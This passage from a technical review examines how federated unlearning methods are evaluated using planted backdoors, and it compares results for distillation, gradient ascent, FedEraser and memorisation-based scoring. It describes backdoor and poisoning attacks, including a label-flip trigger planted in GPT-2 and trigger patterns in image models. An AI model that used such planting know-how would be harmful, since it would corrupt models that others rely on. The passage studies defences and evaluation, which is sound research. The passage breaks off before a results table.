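To repair such damage, Wu and colleagues use distillation, in which one model learns to imitate another's answers. The damaged model is the student and the old global model, with its backdoor, is the teacher. The server feeds both of them unlabelled data without triggers and adjusts the student to minimise

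$$\sum_{x}\tau^2\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\sigma(z_{\text{old}}(x)/\tau),\ \sigma(z_{\text{new}}(x)/\tau)\big)$$

where $z_{\text{old}}(x)$ and $z_{\text{new}}(x)$ are the two models' raw scores for the classes and $\sigma$ turns scores into probabilities. A temperature $\tau$ above 1 evens out the probabilities, so the student also learns which wrong answers the teacher considered plausible. The backdoor should not pass to the student, because a backdoored model behaves normally on inputs without the trigger.

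In the experiments, ten clients with similar data took part in every round, and one of them was the attacker. Each image trigger was meant to turn one class into another, such as trucks into cars. For film reviews, the trigger was a meaningless sentence at the start. Each cell gives clean accuracy and then the backdoor success rate, in per cent:

| Dataset | Before unlearning | Further training only | Retrained model | After subtraction | After distillation |
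|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 98.9 / 98.9 | 99.2 / 77.2 | 98.7 / 0.3 | 93.6 / 0.1 | 98.7 / 0.3 |
| CIFAR-10 (VGG16 network) | 84.1 / 96.2 | 84.2 / 94.3 | 84.3 / 3.8 | 32.9 / 0.0 | 84.8 / 2.2 |
| GTSRB (German traffic signs) | 99.7 / 96.0 | 99.7 / 86.5 | 99.6 / 0.0 | 11.2 / 0.0 | 99.2 / 0.0 |
| IMDB (film reviews) | 92.4 / 100 | 92.2 / 100 | 92.4 / 8.9 | 91.6 / 5.6 | 92.9 / 7.5 |

Subtraction alone badly damaged two of the image models. It did little harm to the film-review model, probably because most of that model's training had happened before the clients fine-tuned it. After distillation, all four models were close to the retrained ones on both measures. When the honest clients just continued training, the backdoor success rates stayed between 77% and 100%, so natural fading cannot explain the result.

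Two further experiments raise doubts about whether the low success rate shows that the client was unlearned. In one, Wu and colleagues skipped the subtraction and distilled the old model into a network with random weights. The success rate was just as low, at 0.5% on MNIST and 1.7% on CIFAR-10 with the same network, though clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 was only 78.6%. Distillation on trigger-free data can therefore remove a backdoor without targeting the client that planted it.

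In the other experiment, four attackers planted backdoors with different triggers and target labels in one MNIST model, and the server removed only one attacker. Subtraction left the other three backdoors working, but the distillation step then suppressed them as well. This helps a defender, but it is an error in client unlearning because a model retrained without the first attacker would still have the other three backdoors. Marking a second client with a backdoor and keeping that client in the federation would reveal such indiscriminate removal, but the standard procedure marks only one client.

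Distillation also requires suitable data. In these experiments, the server had as many images as a single client, drawn from the same source as the clients' images. In a test on MNIST, the method still worked when up to 10% of the server's images carried the trigger. Such data may be easy to find for traffic signs, but a server that coordinates hospitals may have no scans at all.

### Raising the client's loss

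Halimi and colleagues leave the unlearning to the departing client. In ordinary training, a client lowers its loss, a measure of the model's error on its own data. To unlearn, it does the opposite and looks for weights that make the loss as large as possible. This is gradient ascent, and it needs a limit, because the usual loss function has no maximum and the client would otherwise end up with an arbitrary, useless model. The client $i$ therefore solves

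$$\max_{w}\ F_i(w)\quad \text{subject to}\quad \|w-w_{\text{ref}}\|_2\le\delta, \qquad w_{\text{ref}}=\frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{j\ne i}w_j$$

where $F_i$ is the client's average loss and $w_j$ is the model that client $j$ sent in the last round. The constraint keeps the result within a ball of radius $\delta$ around $w_{\text{ref}}$, the average of the other clients' models. The client never sees those models individually, but it knows the final global model and its own last submission, so if all clients have equal weight it can compute $w_{\text{ref}}=(Nw_T-w_i)/(N-1)$.

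If an ascent step takes the weights outside the ball, the client moves them to the nearest point on its surface. The client stops early if accuracy on a held-back part of its data falls below a threshold. In the first version of the paper, the threshold was 12% and the ball's radius was a third of the typical distance between $w_{\text{ref}}$ and a random model. The client then sends its weights to the server, and the remaining clients train for a few rounds without it.

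The trigger weakens because most of the marked client's images carry it. To raise the loss on an image with the pattern and the label "9", the client has to train the model to predict something other than "9". The method therefore trains directly against the behaviour the test measures.

The later version of the paper reports results on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and EMNIST, with a 3 × 3 pixel pattern as the trigger. The experiments used either five clients, with the trigger on 66% of the marked client's images, or ten clients, with the trigger on 80%. On MNIST with five clients, a single round of training after the ascent gave a clean accuracy of 95.3% and a backdoor success rate of 11.38%. With ten clients, the figures were 96.6% and 12.35%, and retraining took more than five rounds to do as well. Across the experiments, retraining required up to 24 times as much communication as the unlearning method.

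The first version, from 2022, covers only MNIST but gives both measures for every stage:

| Model | 5 clients: clean accuracy | Success rate | 10 clients: clean accuracy | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Global model before unlearning | 98.13% | 89.50% | 98.78% | 92.32% |
| Average of the other clients ($w_{\text{ref}}$) | 98.15% | 81.14% | 98.80% | 89.53% |
| After gradient ascent | 15.46% | 0.00% | 46.01% | 0.00% |
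| After one more round without the client | 94.09% | 9.98% | 94.33% | 8.68% |
| Retrained model | 98.38% | 10.03% | 97.26% | 9.91% |

The second row also serves as a small control, since $w_{\text{ref}}$ is the model the server would have had if the marked client had missed the last round. Missing one round lowered the success rate by only 3 to 8 percentage points, because the other clients had all started that round from a model with the backdoor. Nearly all of the remaining drop must come from the ascent.

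The baseline for the 11.38% in the later version is the retrained model's success rate, which was 10.03% in the first version. As in the deletion test, nearly all of that baseline probably comes from images that really belong to the target class, here nines. Halimi and colleagues write that they excluded such images, but they probably did so only when marking the training data. If they had also excluded nines in testing, the retrained model would have mistaken a tenth of the other digits for nines, which is hardly possible with a clean accuracy of 98.38%.

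The unlearned model is then about 1.35 percentage points above the reference. A trace of the backdoor could cause this, but so could ordinary mistakes, because the model's clean accuracy was about three points lower and fours and sevens are easy to confuse with nines. A tester could tell the two apart by counting how often the model predicts "9" for the same images without the pattern. The 0.00% after gradient ascent is no better than 10%, since a model that never predicts "9" when the pattern is present also misclassifies real nines that carry the pattern.

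In a later variant, *Subspace based Federated Unlearning*, Li, Shen and colleagues (2023) replace the ball, arguing that staying close to $w_{\text{ref}}$ does not guarantee a good model. The remaining clients send the server a summary of the inputs that each layer of the network receives from their data. The server then removes, from the ascent step of the client being unlearned, every direction that would change a layer's output on those inputs. If a layer multiplies its input $x$ by weights $W$, a change $\Delta W$ leaves the output the same whenever $\Delta W x = 0$. The paper also scores the method with a backdoor. This test probably suits the method well, because the trigger is the main difference between the marked client's images and everyone else's.

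### Replaying stored updates

Liu, Ma and colleagues (2020) introduced *FedEraser* in a paper also titled *Federated Unlearning*. The server stores all the clients' updates at regular intervals during training. When a client leaves, the server returns to the initial weights, which no client had influenced, and repeats the training in a shortened form with the remaining clients.

The remaining clients' old updates still reflect the departed client's influence, so each of these clients trains briefly from the reconstructed model, which shows the direction its update should now take. The server combines this direction with the length of the old update:

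$$\tilde U_k=\|U_k\|\,\frac{\hat U_k}{\|\hat U_k\|}$$

Here $U_k$ is client $k$'s stored update and $\hat U_k$ is its update from the brief training. Suppose the stored update changed two weights by 0.03 and 0.04, a length of 0.05, and the brief training changes them by 0.008 and −0.006, a length of 0.01. The server scales the new update to length 0.05, which gives 0.04 and −0.03. It averages these recalibrated updates across clients, adds the result to the model and moves on to the next stored round. The first round needs no recalibration because every client started it from clean weights.

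Reconstruction is faster than retraining because it skips rounds and shortens local training. If the server stores updates from every second round and clients do half the usual local training, reconstruction should be four times as fast, but the server has to store many updates.

The trigger has little effect after FedEraser because the new model never learns it. No remaining client has the pattern, and the method doesn't use the departed client's updates. The trigger could only have left a trace in the lengths of the remaining clients' old updates, which could hardly encode a particular pixel pattern. FedEraser is therefore much closer to retraining than the other two families are. Liu and colleagues tested it with membership inference, and its backdoor scores come from later comparisons.

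### The methods side by side

Nguyen, Vu and colleagues (2023), in *An Empirical Study of Federated Unlearning*, compared gradient ascent and FedEraser with two simpler methods: the remaining clients just continue training, or the departing client trains on its own images with random labels, which is called flipping. The study used five clients with similar data, and 90% of the marked client's images carried a 3 × 3 square.

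In the main CIFAR-10 test, the clients trained together for 100 rounds. Ten rounds of unlearning followed, and then 30 rounds of ordinary training without the marked client. Before unlearning, clean accuracy was 76.5% and the success rate was 98.4%. The table gives clean accuracy and then the success rate, in per cent.

| Method | After unlearning | After 30 more rounds | Speed compared with retraining |
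|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining | 79.6 / 9.5 | 79.6 / 10.1 | 1 |
| Continued training | 79.9 / 84.5 | 80.0 / 48.8 | 6.7 times |
| Gradient ascent | 56.7 / 0.0 | 80.5 / 10.0 | 33 times |
| FedEraser | 40.1 / 5.9 | 80.3 / 10.2 | 7.3 times |
| Flipping | 70.3 / 12.7 | 80.6 / 9.3 | 5.5 times |

Gradient ascent, FedEraser and flipping all ended within one percentage point of the retrained model on both measures. Nguyen and colleagues correctly conclude that continued training does not remove the backdoor, but on CIFAR-10 it did lower the success rate from 98.4% to 48.8% over 40 rounds, more than half of the total fall under the other methods. Comparing only the final figures would therefore overstate what those methods achieved. The figures after ten rounds are better evidence, because continued training had lowered the success rate only to 84.5% by then. On MNIST, continued training hardly weakened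 the backdoor, which still worked 95.7% of the time after 20 rounds.

The ranking changed when the client left early, after 20 rounds on CIFAR-10. Gradient ascent suppressed the backdoor at first, but the success rate climbed back to almost 100% during the later training, although the marked client took no part and no other client had the trigger. When Nguyen and colleagues also cut the unlearning phase to two rounds, flipping also failed. FedEraser worked in both cases, but with the longer unlearning phase it was only 1.1 times as fast as retraining. They recommend retraining in that situation.

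They also let the client return with its marked data, and count a quick return of the backdoor as an advantage. After one phase of unlearning and 30 clean rounds on CIFAR-10, the backdoor's success rate at the start of the client's return was 67.2% with gradient ascent and 65.9% with flipping, but 0.0% for FedEraser and the retrained model. Quick relearning could mean that some of the client's influence remained in the model. However, clean accuracy at that point had dropped to 34.6% with FedEraser and 29.5% for the retrained model, so their 0.0% rates may only reflect temporary damage.

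### Recent tests

Papers from 2025 and 2026 still use much the same test. *f-FUM* (Karimian, Bagheri and colleagues, 2026) copies both set-ups from Halimi and colleagues, with five clients and 66% or ten clients and 80%, and uses their method as a baseline. In the *f-FUM* method, clients push the model's answers on the data to be forgotten away from the old model's answers, then pull its answers on the remaining data back towards them. *FedCARE* (2026) also uses ten clients and plants the trigger as Halimi and colleagues do.

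An unlearning method produces a series of models, and reporting the one with the lowest backdoor success rate makes the method look better than it is. To avoid this, Karimian and colleagues give every method the same number of exchanges between server and clients, pick the model with the best clean accuracy on separate validation data, and report all the measures for that model. But their three repetitions all start from the same trained model, so the spread they report leaves out differences between training runs.

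Some recent methods leave much of the backdoor in place. *Causal Unlearning in Collaborative Optimization* (2026) reports a method that took 4.34 seconds, compared with 1,868 seconds for retraining, and lowered clean accuracy by only 0.04%. The backdoor's success rate fell from 84.35% to 71.37%, only about 17% of the reduction achieved by retraining, which brought it down to 9.64%. The paper presents the method as a first-line defence, with retraining to follow later, but the backdoor would still work on most images until then.

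The target backdoor success rate also varies. *Fully Decentralized Certified Unlearning* (2025), which studies clients that pass a model along without a server, aims for about 10%, the rate expected from random guessing. As with the deletion test, the right target is the retrained model's rate on the same images, which can be far below 10%.

### Do triggered images regain their true label?

Balordi, Stella and colleagues (2025), in *Tackling Federated Unlearning as a Parameter Estimation Problem*, add a measure that most of these tests lack. They count how many triggered images the model classifies correctly, excluding images that belong to the target class. They call this "backdoor accuracy", but Halimi and colleagues use that term for the success rate, so "recovery of the true label" is clearer.

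The method resets weights that matter much more to the departing client's data than to the data as a whole. For each weight, it calculates the ratio of the loss's curvature on the client's data to its curvature on all the data. The weights with the highest ratios return to their values from before training. The experiment used an MNIST model with five clients and a backdoor with a 3 × 3 white pattern and the target label "9", and was repeated 20 times.

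| Model | Backdoor success rate | Recovery of the true label | Any other label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 99.99% | 0.01% | 0.00% |
| After the reset | 10.14% | 57.41% | 32.45% |
| Retrained model | 0.11% | 99.14% | 0.75% |

The last column is 100% minus the sum of the other two. The unlearned model labeled 10.14% of the triggered images "9", about 90 times the retrained model's rate of 0.11%. This success rate still nearly meets the goal set by Balordi and colleagues, which is random guessing, or 10%. The unlearned model also gave nearly a third of the triggered images some other wrong label. Unlearning moved the success rate 90% of the way to the retrained model's, but it moved the rate of correct labels only 58% of the way.

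The wrong labels could mean that the pattern still disrupts the model's predictions, even though it no longer reliably leads to "9". They could also come from general damage, since the reset wipes many weights and these results include no repair training. The backdoor results do not include clean accuracy, which would help distinguish the two explanations. The outcome also varied widely between runs, with standard deviations of about 10 percentage points for the success rate and 21 for recovery.

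Researchers can easily measure recovery of the true label because they already have the triggered images and their correct labels. Measuring it also reveals when a method has only trained the model to avoid the target label. This could in principle happen with flipping, or with gradient ascent before the repair rounds, since neither trains the model on the correct label for a triggered image.

### Few clients and heavily marked data

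The main experiments have only five or ten clients, and usually all of them take part in every round. This resembles a federation of organisations but not one of phones. The data are small images of digits, clothes, traffic signs or everyday objects, except in a few tests on text, such as the film reviews. The trigger is typically one visible patch in the same place in every image.

These tests also mark a large share of the images. With five equal clients and 66% of one client's images marked, 13% of all training images in the federation carry the trigger. With ten equal clients and 80% of one client's images marked, the share is 8%, and in the comparison by Nguyen and colleagues it is 18%. *Adversarial Update-Based Federated Unlearning for Poisoned Model Recovery* (2026), which compares a new method with FedEraser and two related methods on MNIST, marks only 10% of each malicious client's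 data.

Marking most of a client's images ensures a strong backdoor to remove, but it also makes the client very unlike a real one. In the ten-client version on MNIST, the marked client has 6,000 images, of which 4,800 carry the pattern and a false label. The other 1,200 are ordinary digits, and the remaining clients have 54,000 more like them. Removing this client therefore mostly means removing the backdoor. The false labels make that easier because, as *Rethinking Federated Unlearning via the Lens of Memorization* (2026) points out, they conflict with what the model learns from the remaining clients' data.

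## Why a low success rate says little about a client's ordinary data

A client that leaves a federation will usually have no triggers or false labels in its data. If a hospital withdraws, for example, client unlearning has to remove what the model learned from the hospital's correctly labelled scans. A backdoor test can show whether this has worked only if the model forgets the trigger and the ordinary data together. In *Rethinking Federated Unlearning via the Lens of Memorization*, Wei, Zhang and colleagues argue that the trigger can disappear while the model keeps much of what it memorised.

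### Data that conflict and data that overlap

No other client has the trigger pattern, so everything the model has learned about it came from the marked client. That client's pictures of dogs with the pattern are falsely labelled "truck". The other clients' pictures of dogs are labelled "dog", so when the remaining clients continue training, their data pushes the model back towards "dog".

A client's ordinary pictures of dogs look much like everyone else's and have the same label, so a model retrained without that client will still classify most of them correctly. Wei and colleagues measured this on CIFAR-10 with ten clients. The original model classified 99.37% of the departing client's training images correctly, and three retrained models scored between 79.06% and 80.49%. Only about 19 to 20 percentage points of the original accuracy depended on the client's participation.

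Those 19 points come largely from images that the model has memorised, such as a dog photographed from an odd angle. A retrained model often gets these images wrong because the other clients have nothing similar. The other clients' data also don't contradict the images' labels, so further training on those data does little to make the original model forget them. An unlearning method could therefore remove the trigger, which the other clients' data do contradict, without making the model forget the memorised images.

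Wei and colleagues also express this in terms of information. Let $\Phi$ be the model's weights, $D_u$ the departing client's data and $D_r$ the remaining clients' data. What unlearning has to remove is the information that $D_u$ adds to what $D_r$ already provides:

$$I(\Phi; D_u \mid D_r) = \mathrm{Unq}(\Phi; D_u) + \mathrm{Syn}(\Phi; D_r, D_u)$$

$\mathrm{Unq}$ is information found only in the departing client's data, and $\mathrm{Syn}$ is information that only the two sets together provide. Neither term includes information that both sets contain, because a retrained model would learn it anyway. A backdoor belongs entirely to $\mathrm{Unq}$, while ordinary data contain both unique and shared information.

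The paper then drops $\mathrm{Syn}$ as negligible, which leaves memorised information as the only target. It justifies this with an approximation that works when the original and retrained models are close together. But in one of its own experiments, the loss rose sharply and then fell along the straight line from the original model to a retrained one. The two models therefore lie in separate low-loss regions, and may not be close enough for the approximation to work. The objection to backdoor tests does not depend on this step, because it requires only that the model memorises some of a client's ordinary data.

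There are practical reasons to leave shared information in the model. Removing it lowers the model's accuracy and does the most harm to clients whose data resemble the departed client's. The model would also soon relearn the information from the remaining data.

### Continued training on both kinds of data

Wei and colleagues trained two ResNet-18 models on CIFAR-10, each in a federation of ten clients. The client that would later leave had ordinary data in one federation and backdoor data in the other. After it left, the other nine clients continued training without any unlearning step. The model trained with the backdoor data quickly forgot it, but the other model's accuracy on the departed client's ordinary data fell only slightly.

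These results appear only as curves, without exact figures, but a related experiment gives figures for ordinary data when all clients have nearly the same mix of classes. After continued training, the model still classified 99.60% of the departed client's images correctly, compared with 77.76% for retrained models. The model had therefore lost almost none of the accuracy that depended on the client's data.

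Continued training quickly removed the backdoor in the experiment by Wei and colleagues, but backdoors often survived further training in the comparisons by Nguyen, Vu and colleagues and by Wu, Zhu and colleagues. The triggers and training settings differed, so it is hard to say what caused the difference in results.

This may be partly because a trigger's two special properties have opposite effects. Conflict with the other clients' data weakens the backdoor, but uniqueness can protect it, since no other client trains the model on pictures with the pattern. If the network recognises a triggered dog mostly with weights it also uses for ordinary dogs, the conflict will probably have the stronger effect. If the backdoor depends on weights that training on ordinary pictures hardly changes, as Neurotoxin's does, it can last a long time.

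The experiment also used separate models for the two kinds of data, so it does not show that a model can lose a trigger and still retain memorised images. A more direct test would mark half of a client's images, leave the other half unchanged and track both in one model.

### Scoring examples by memorisation

Accuracy on all of a client's data combines images that any model would get right with images that only a model trained on them would. To separate them, Wei and colleagues adapt a memorisation score from work by Feldman and Zhang. For an image $x$ with label $y$, it is

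$$\mathrm{mem}(x,y)=\Pr[\Phi(x)=y]-\frac{1}{J}\sum_{j=1}^{J}\Pr[\Phi_r^{\,j}(x)=y]$$

where $\Phi$ is now the original model and $\Phi_r^{\,1},\dots,\Phi_r^{\,J}$ are models retrained without the client. Using several retrained models matters because chance decides how any one of them classifies an unusual image. Suppose the original model classifies a photograph correctly but only one of five retrained models does. The score is 1 − 0.2 = 0.8. If all five get it right, the score is 0, and there is nothing about that photograph to unlearn.

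They rank the client's images by this score and divide them into four groups of 5% each, starting with the most memorised, and a fifth with the remaining 80%. After unlearning, the model's accuracy in every group should match that of the retrained models. Higher accuracy means the model has kept information it should have lost, and lower accuracy means unlearning has removed too much.

The table shows accuracies in per cent on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, with ten clients and evenly distributed data. Gradient ascent here means the method of Halimi and colleagues, in which the departing client raises the loss on its own data before the other clients repair the model. FedOSD is a later method of the same kind, and FedMemPrune is the method Wei and colleagues propose.

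| Model | Most memorised 5% | Next 5% | Least memorised 80% | All the client's images | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained | 23.20 | 27.07 | 91.14 | 81.37 | 62.29 |
| Gradient ascent | 51.47 | 54.93 | 82.77 | 78.89 | 52.56 |
| FedOSD | 54.00 | 47.87 | 85.72 | 81.21 | 58.55 |
| FedMemPrune | 30.80 | 28.67 | 89.47 | 80.80 | 63.33 |

After gradient ascent, accuracy on the client's most memorised images was 51.47%, more than twice the retrained models' 23.20%. The average over all the client's images hides this. It was 78.89%, compared with 81.37% after retraining, which seems to show that gradient ascent forgot slightly too much. Excess accuracy on the four most memorised groups raises the average by about 4.0 percentage points, but lost accuracy on the other 80% of images lowers it by about 6.7. For FedOSD, these errors cancel almost completely, leaving its average within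 0.16 points of the retrained models' average.

Gradient ascent therefore removed too much shared knowledge and too little memorised knowledge. Clean accuracy fell to 52.56%, almost ten points below retraining, which is consistent with this. A likely reason is that the easiest way to raise a client's average loss is to damage features that many of its images share, and this damage has less effect on what the model has stored about individual images.

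The same pattern appeared on EMNIST, where the letters and digits are easier to classify. After gradient ascent, accuracy on all the client's images was 96.67%, within 0.57 points of the retrained model, but accuracy on the most memorised 5% was still 19 points higher than the retrained model's. On CIFAR-10, the gap on the most memorised 5% was 45 points, and accuracy on all the client's images was also 4.6 points too high, which would have given some warning that unlearning was incomplete.

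### How far to trust the groups

FedMemPrune does best in the table, but Wei and colleagues designed both the method and the score. The method finds the weights that the remaining clients' updates hardly change, on the theory that these hold much of the memorised information. It resets them to new random values, and the remaining clients then retrain the model for a while. With 40% of the weights reset, this came close to full retraining in about half the time. The score measures exactly what the method tries to remove, and Wei and colleagues also ran the competing methods, perhaps with unsuitable settings. Neither point is enough to explain a gap of 28 percentage points, but the ranking of the methods needs independent confirmation.

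The retrained models' accuracy on the most memorised group may also be too low. If the same models were used to select the images, the selection itself would lower their accuracy, and a newly retrained model would do better. The variation between models suggests that this may have happened. In one CIFAR-10 experiment, the retrained models' accuracy on the group had a mean of 15.07% and a standard deviation of 10.66 percentage points. Three models would produce those figures if one got every image wrong and the other two each got 22.6% right.

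If the 23.20% for CIFAR-100 is also an average of three models, and one of them got every image in the group wrong, the other two would average 34.8%. That is still well below the 51.47% after gradient ascent, so the main finding would hold even in this extreme case. However, FedMemPrune's 30.80% would no longer count as too high.

The score requires several retrained models and access to the departing client's data, so it is a laboratory tool that a client could not use when leaving. Researchers can still use it to check whether unlearning methods that pass a backdoor test also remove the influence of ordinary data.

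### How much the clients' data overlap

Wei and colleagues repeated the continued-training experiment with different values of α, which controls how similar the clients' class distributions are. The table shows percentage accuracy on the departed client's CIFAR-10 images.

| Class mix | Continued training: all images | Most memorised 5% | Retrained: all images | Most memorised 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
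| Nearly the same for every client (α = 10) | 99.60 | 100.00 | 77.76 | 7.00 |
| Moderately different (α = 1) | 97.73 | 100.00 | 74.19 | 15.07 |
| Very different (α = 0.1) | 56.41 | 92.79 | 41.30 | 48.39 |
| One class per client (α → 0) | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

When the clients had nearly the same mix of data, the model still classified all of the most memorised images correctly after continued training. Wei and colleagues describe this as a failure to remove overlapping information. By their own argument, however, overlapping information should stay, and continued training failed to remove the memorised part.

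At the other extreme, each client had a class of its own. For example, after the only client with pictures of ships left, the others trained the model to give every picture some other label. The model then got all the ship pictures wrong, just as a retrained model would. Ordinary data behave like marked data here because only one client has them and the other clients train the model away from their label.

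That last row is weak evidence about useful models, though, because clean accuracy was 16.26% after continued training and 13.92% after retraining, only slightly better than guessing among ten classes. The row with α = 0.1 is more informative because the models still worked, with clean accuracies of about 51% to 55%. In that row, continued training removed much of the client's influence, but accuracy on the most memorised images was still almost twice that of retrained models.

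### Unusual data with correct labels

Halimi and colleagues' second test, which used mirrored images, shows that data can look distinctive to a person without giving a model anything unique to learn. One client flipped 66% or 80% of its images horizontally but kept their correct labels. No client used data augmentation, the common practice of adding altered copies of training images, so the other clients did not produce mirrored images by accident.

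This test worked on MNIST and EMNIST because many digits and letters change shape when mirrored. Both retraining and gradient ascent lowered accuracy on mirrored characters. But in CIFAR-10, a mirrored truck still looks like a truck, so the retrained model did about as well on mirrored pictures as on ordinary ones. An unlearned model might still have memorised some of the client's pictures, but a test on new mirrored pictures cannot measure that.

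The experiments also suggest that unlearning correctly labelled data takes more communication than unlearning a backdoor. Compared with retraining, gradient ascent reduced communication by a factor of up to 24 in the backdoor tests, but only up to 5.8 in the mirror tests. On MNIST, reaching a clean accuracy of 98.13% took 167 MB of communication after unlearning the backdoor and 566 MB after unlearning mirrored digits.

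This comparison is weaker than it looks, because the figure for retraining also rose, from 453 MB to 1,039 MB. Retraining used only the remaining clients, whose digits were ordinary in both tests, so its figure should have stayed about the same. Chance or some difference in the settings may account for part of the increase for both methods.

### Poisoned data that survive unlearning

A backdoor test still detects an unlearning method that does nothing or that leaves most of the backdoor in place. If the server ignores the unlearning request, the backdoor's success rate will stay close to that of a control model without unlearning, as it did for the update-subtracting methods that Gao and colleagues tested.

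Some poisoned data are also harder to remove than ordinary data. In *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks*, Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues (2024) tested eight unlearning methods without federated learning, using a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 and the language model GPT-2 fine-tuned on film reviews. The methods included continued training on clean data, plain gradient ascent and several more elaborate techniques. Each method was given every poisoned example to remove and could use up to 10% of the computation of the original training.

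One attack put a backdoor in the film reviews. The attacker changed the labels of the 355 training reviews containing the word "Disney" so that the model would answer "Disney" when asked for a review's sentiment. In an attack on the image model, small changes to training pictures made it misclassify test pictures chosen in advance, although all the training labels were correct. None of the methods removed either attack as well as retraining. Gradient ascent had some success with the images, but it lowered clean accuracy by well over 10%.

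Continued training worked much better against an attack designed to lower the model's overall accuracy. With 1,250 poisoned pictures, 2.5% of the training set, clean accuracy was 69.62%. Continuing training for ten epochs, or passes over the clean data, raised it to 86.69%. But training a new model for ten epochs gave 89.24%, so even here the unlearning methods had no advantage over starting again.

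The most relevant attack for client unlearning does no visible harm. Pawelczyk and colleagues added faint random noise to some training pictures, kept the correct labels and stored a copy of the noise. They then checked whether the model's response to each clean picture was correlated with the noise it had seen in training. For a picture $z$, they computed

$$I_z=\frac{\langle g_z,\,\xi_z\rangle}{\varepsilon\,\|g_z\|}$$

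Here $\xi_z$ is the noise, $\varepsilon$ is its standard deviation, and $g_z$ is the direction in which changing the clean picture's pixels raises the model's loss fastest. If the model has never been trained on the noise, $I_z$ follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Training on the noise shifts the mean above 0, and perfect unlearning would return it to 0.

Suppose the mean is 0.3 after unlearning. Only about 2% of the noisy pictures would then exceed a threshold that 1% of unrelated noise exceeds, so a single picture is very weak evidence. But the average over 750 pictures has a standard error of about 0.037, so a shift of 0.3 would be about eight standard errors and easy to detect.

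None of the eight methods removed this trace completely. Most of them did well on a standard membership inference test, which uses a model's loss to infer whether a picture was in its training data. An auditor who relied on that test could have concluded that the methods worked. But the test was weak even before unlearning, when it identified few of the training pictures if its false alarm rate was kept low.

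Results also depended on the task. The SCRUB method reduced the trace of the noise in GPT-2 but failed to reverse the targeted attack or the general loss of accuracy. *MUBox* (2025), a framework for comparing unlearning methods, also found that success depended on the type and setting of the attack. One method could remove 2,500 deliberately mislabelled CIFAR-10 pictures without losing test accuracy, but could not do the same for 5,000.

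### Why the order of difficulty can reverse

Pawelczyk and colleagues offer two explanations for why poison persists. One is that poisoned examples move the model further than the same number of ordinary examples, so a method with limited computation cannot move it back. The other is that poisoned examples move the model in a direction almost at right angles to the changes that clean data produce, so further training on clean data would never reverse the movement.

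They tested these explanations on linear and logistic regression, using features from a ResNet-18. Deleting poisoned examples required a larger change than deleting random clean ones. But for the logistic-regression comparison they used the targeted and accuracy-lowering attacks, neither of which has a trigger that works on any picture. Deep networks trained with a conventional backdoor may behave differently.

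The second explanation seems to contradict Wei and colleagues, who found that clean training quickly removed a backdoor. Both may be right if the persistence of a trace depends on how strongly the remaining data conflict with what the model learned. Poison that lowers accuracy on ordinary pictures conflicts with those pictures, and continued training repaired most of that damage. Faint noise with correct labels conflicts with nothing, and its trace remained. The "Disney" reviews had false labels, but after their deletion no training review contained the word, so nothing directly corrected the model's response to it. This interpretation draws on different experiments, none of which tested it directly.

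If this is right, marked data are easiest to forget in a typical unlearning test. There, the departing client puts a visible pattern and a false label on most of its images, while the other clients have many correctly labelled pictures of the same objects. Gradient ascent makes the test even easier to pass, because the departing client trains the model directly against the trigger. Memorised ordinary images are harder to remove, since the remaining clients have no data that contradict them.

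Marked data can be harder to forget when the labels are correct, the trigger has little connection with the remaining data, or the backdoor lies in weights that the other clients rarely change. Ordinary data can be easy to forget. Much of a typical client's data needs no forgetting because the model learns the same things from the other clients' data. The influence of a client can also fade quickly if no other client has data from one of its classes.

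If the backdoor's success rate after unlearning stays as high as in a control model, the marked data still influence the model, and the method has failed for that client. The method might still work for a client whose data are all ordinary, because the trigger may be harder to remove than ordinary data.

A low success rate is less informative about the client's ordinary data. Suppose a hospital contributed 5,000 scans, of which 250 show rare conditions that no other hospital has seen. The trigger could stop working completely while the model still recognised those 250 scans from training. A check on all 5,000 scans could also miss this if the model had become slightly worse on the common conditions. The patients with rare conditions would then have the most information left in the model, even though the hospital had passed both checks.

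## Why a low success rate may not mean that the backdoor is gone

A backdoor test measures only how often one trigger causes the model to give one target output. After unlearning, that trigger may no longer work, but other patterns may still cause the target output. The trigger may also still cause errors, but with a different wrong output that the test does not count. In both cases, the success rate is low although part of the backdoor remains.

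### A direction that leads to the target label

An image network turns a picture into a list of numbers called features, and its last layer uses them to compute a score for each class. *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* (Abad, Franch and colleagues, 2026) argues that training with a trigger creates a direction in the features that leads to the target label, and that many different patterns can move a picture's features in that direction.

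To find the direction, they average the features of pictures that the model classifies correctly. They then stamp the trigger on the same pictures and average the features again. The direction is the difference between the two averages, scaled to length 1:

$$d=\frac{\mu_{\text{trig}}-\mu_{\text{clean}}}{\|\mu_{\text{trig}}-\mu_{\text{clean}}\|}$$

Let $W$ be the matrix of the last layer's weights. Moving the features a distance $s$ along $d$ adds $s\,Wd$ to the class scores. Abad and colleagues found that $Wd$ had a large positive entry for the target label and small entries for the other classes. Suppose the target label is "truck", its entry is 2, and the other entries are 0. If a picture of a dog scores 9 for "dog" and 1 for "truck", any shift of more than 4 along $d$ changes the answer to "truck". It doesn't matter which pixels caused the shift, because the last layer receives only the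 features.

They checked this on a CIFAR-10 model by moving the features of 100 pictures without changing the pixels. The average probability of the target label rose from about 7% to about 90% at 60% of the full distance, and to almost 100% at the full distance. The direction therefore does lead to the target label, but this does not show that the backdoor created it, because every classifier has directions that lead from one class to another. Even in a model without a backdoor, moving from the features of an average dog to those of an average truck would change the predicted label to "truck".

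### New patterns after a repair

The experiments covered CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet, two architectures (ResNet-18 and VGG-19) and four triggers. The triggers were a white 3 × 3 square, a faint Hello Kitty picture blended into the whole image, a slight warping of the image, and a pattern that a second network generated separately for each image. Either 5% or 10% of the training images carried the trigger and the target label. Abad and colleagues trained every model in one place, so there were no clients and no averaging.

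They then searched for a new pattern for each picture, adjusting the pixels in small steps to make the target label more likely and move the features along $d$. In the main experiments, no pixel could change by more than 32/255, about an eighth of the brightness range. Before any repair, the search reached the target label for 92% to 100% of CIFAR-10 pictures. Its lowest result was 63%, on Tiny-ImageNet.

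Two repair methods were meant to remove the backdoor. BAN fine-tunes the model while disturbing its neurons, and NAD fine-tunes it to imitate the inner workings of a clean model. The table gives the backdoor's success rates in per cent for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10.

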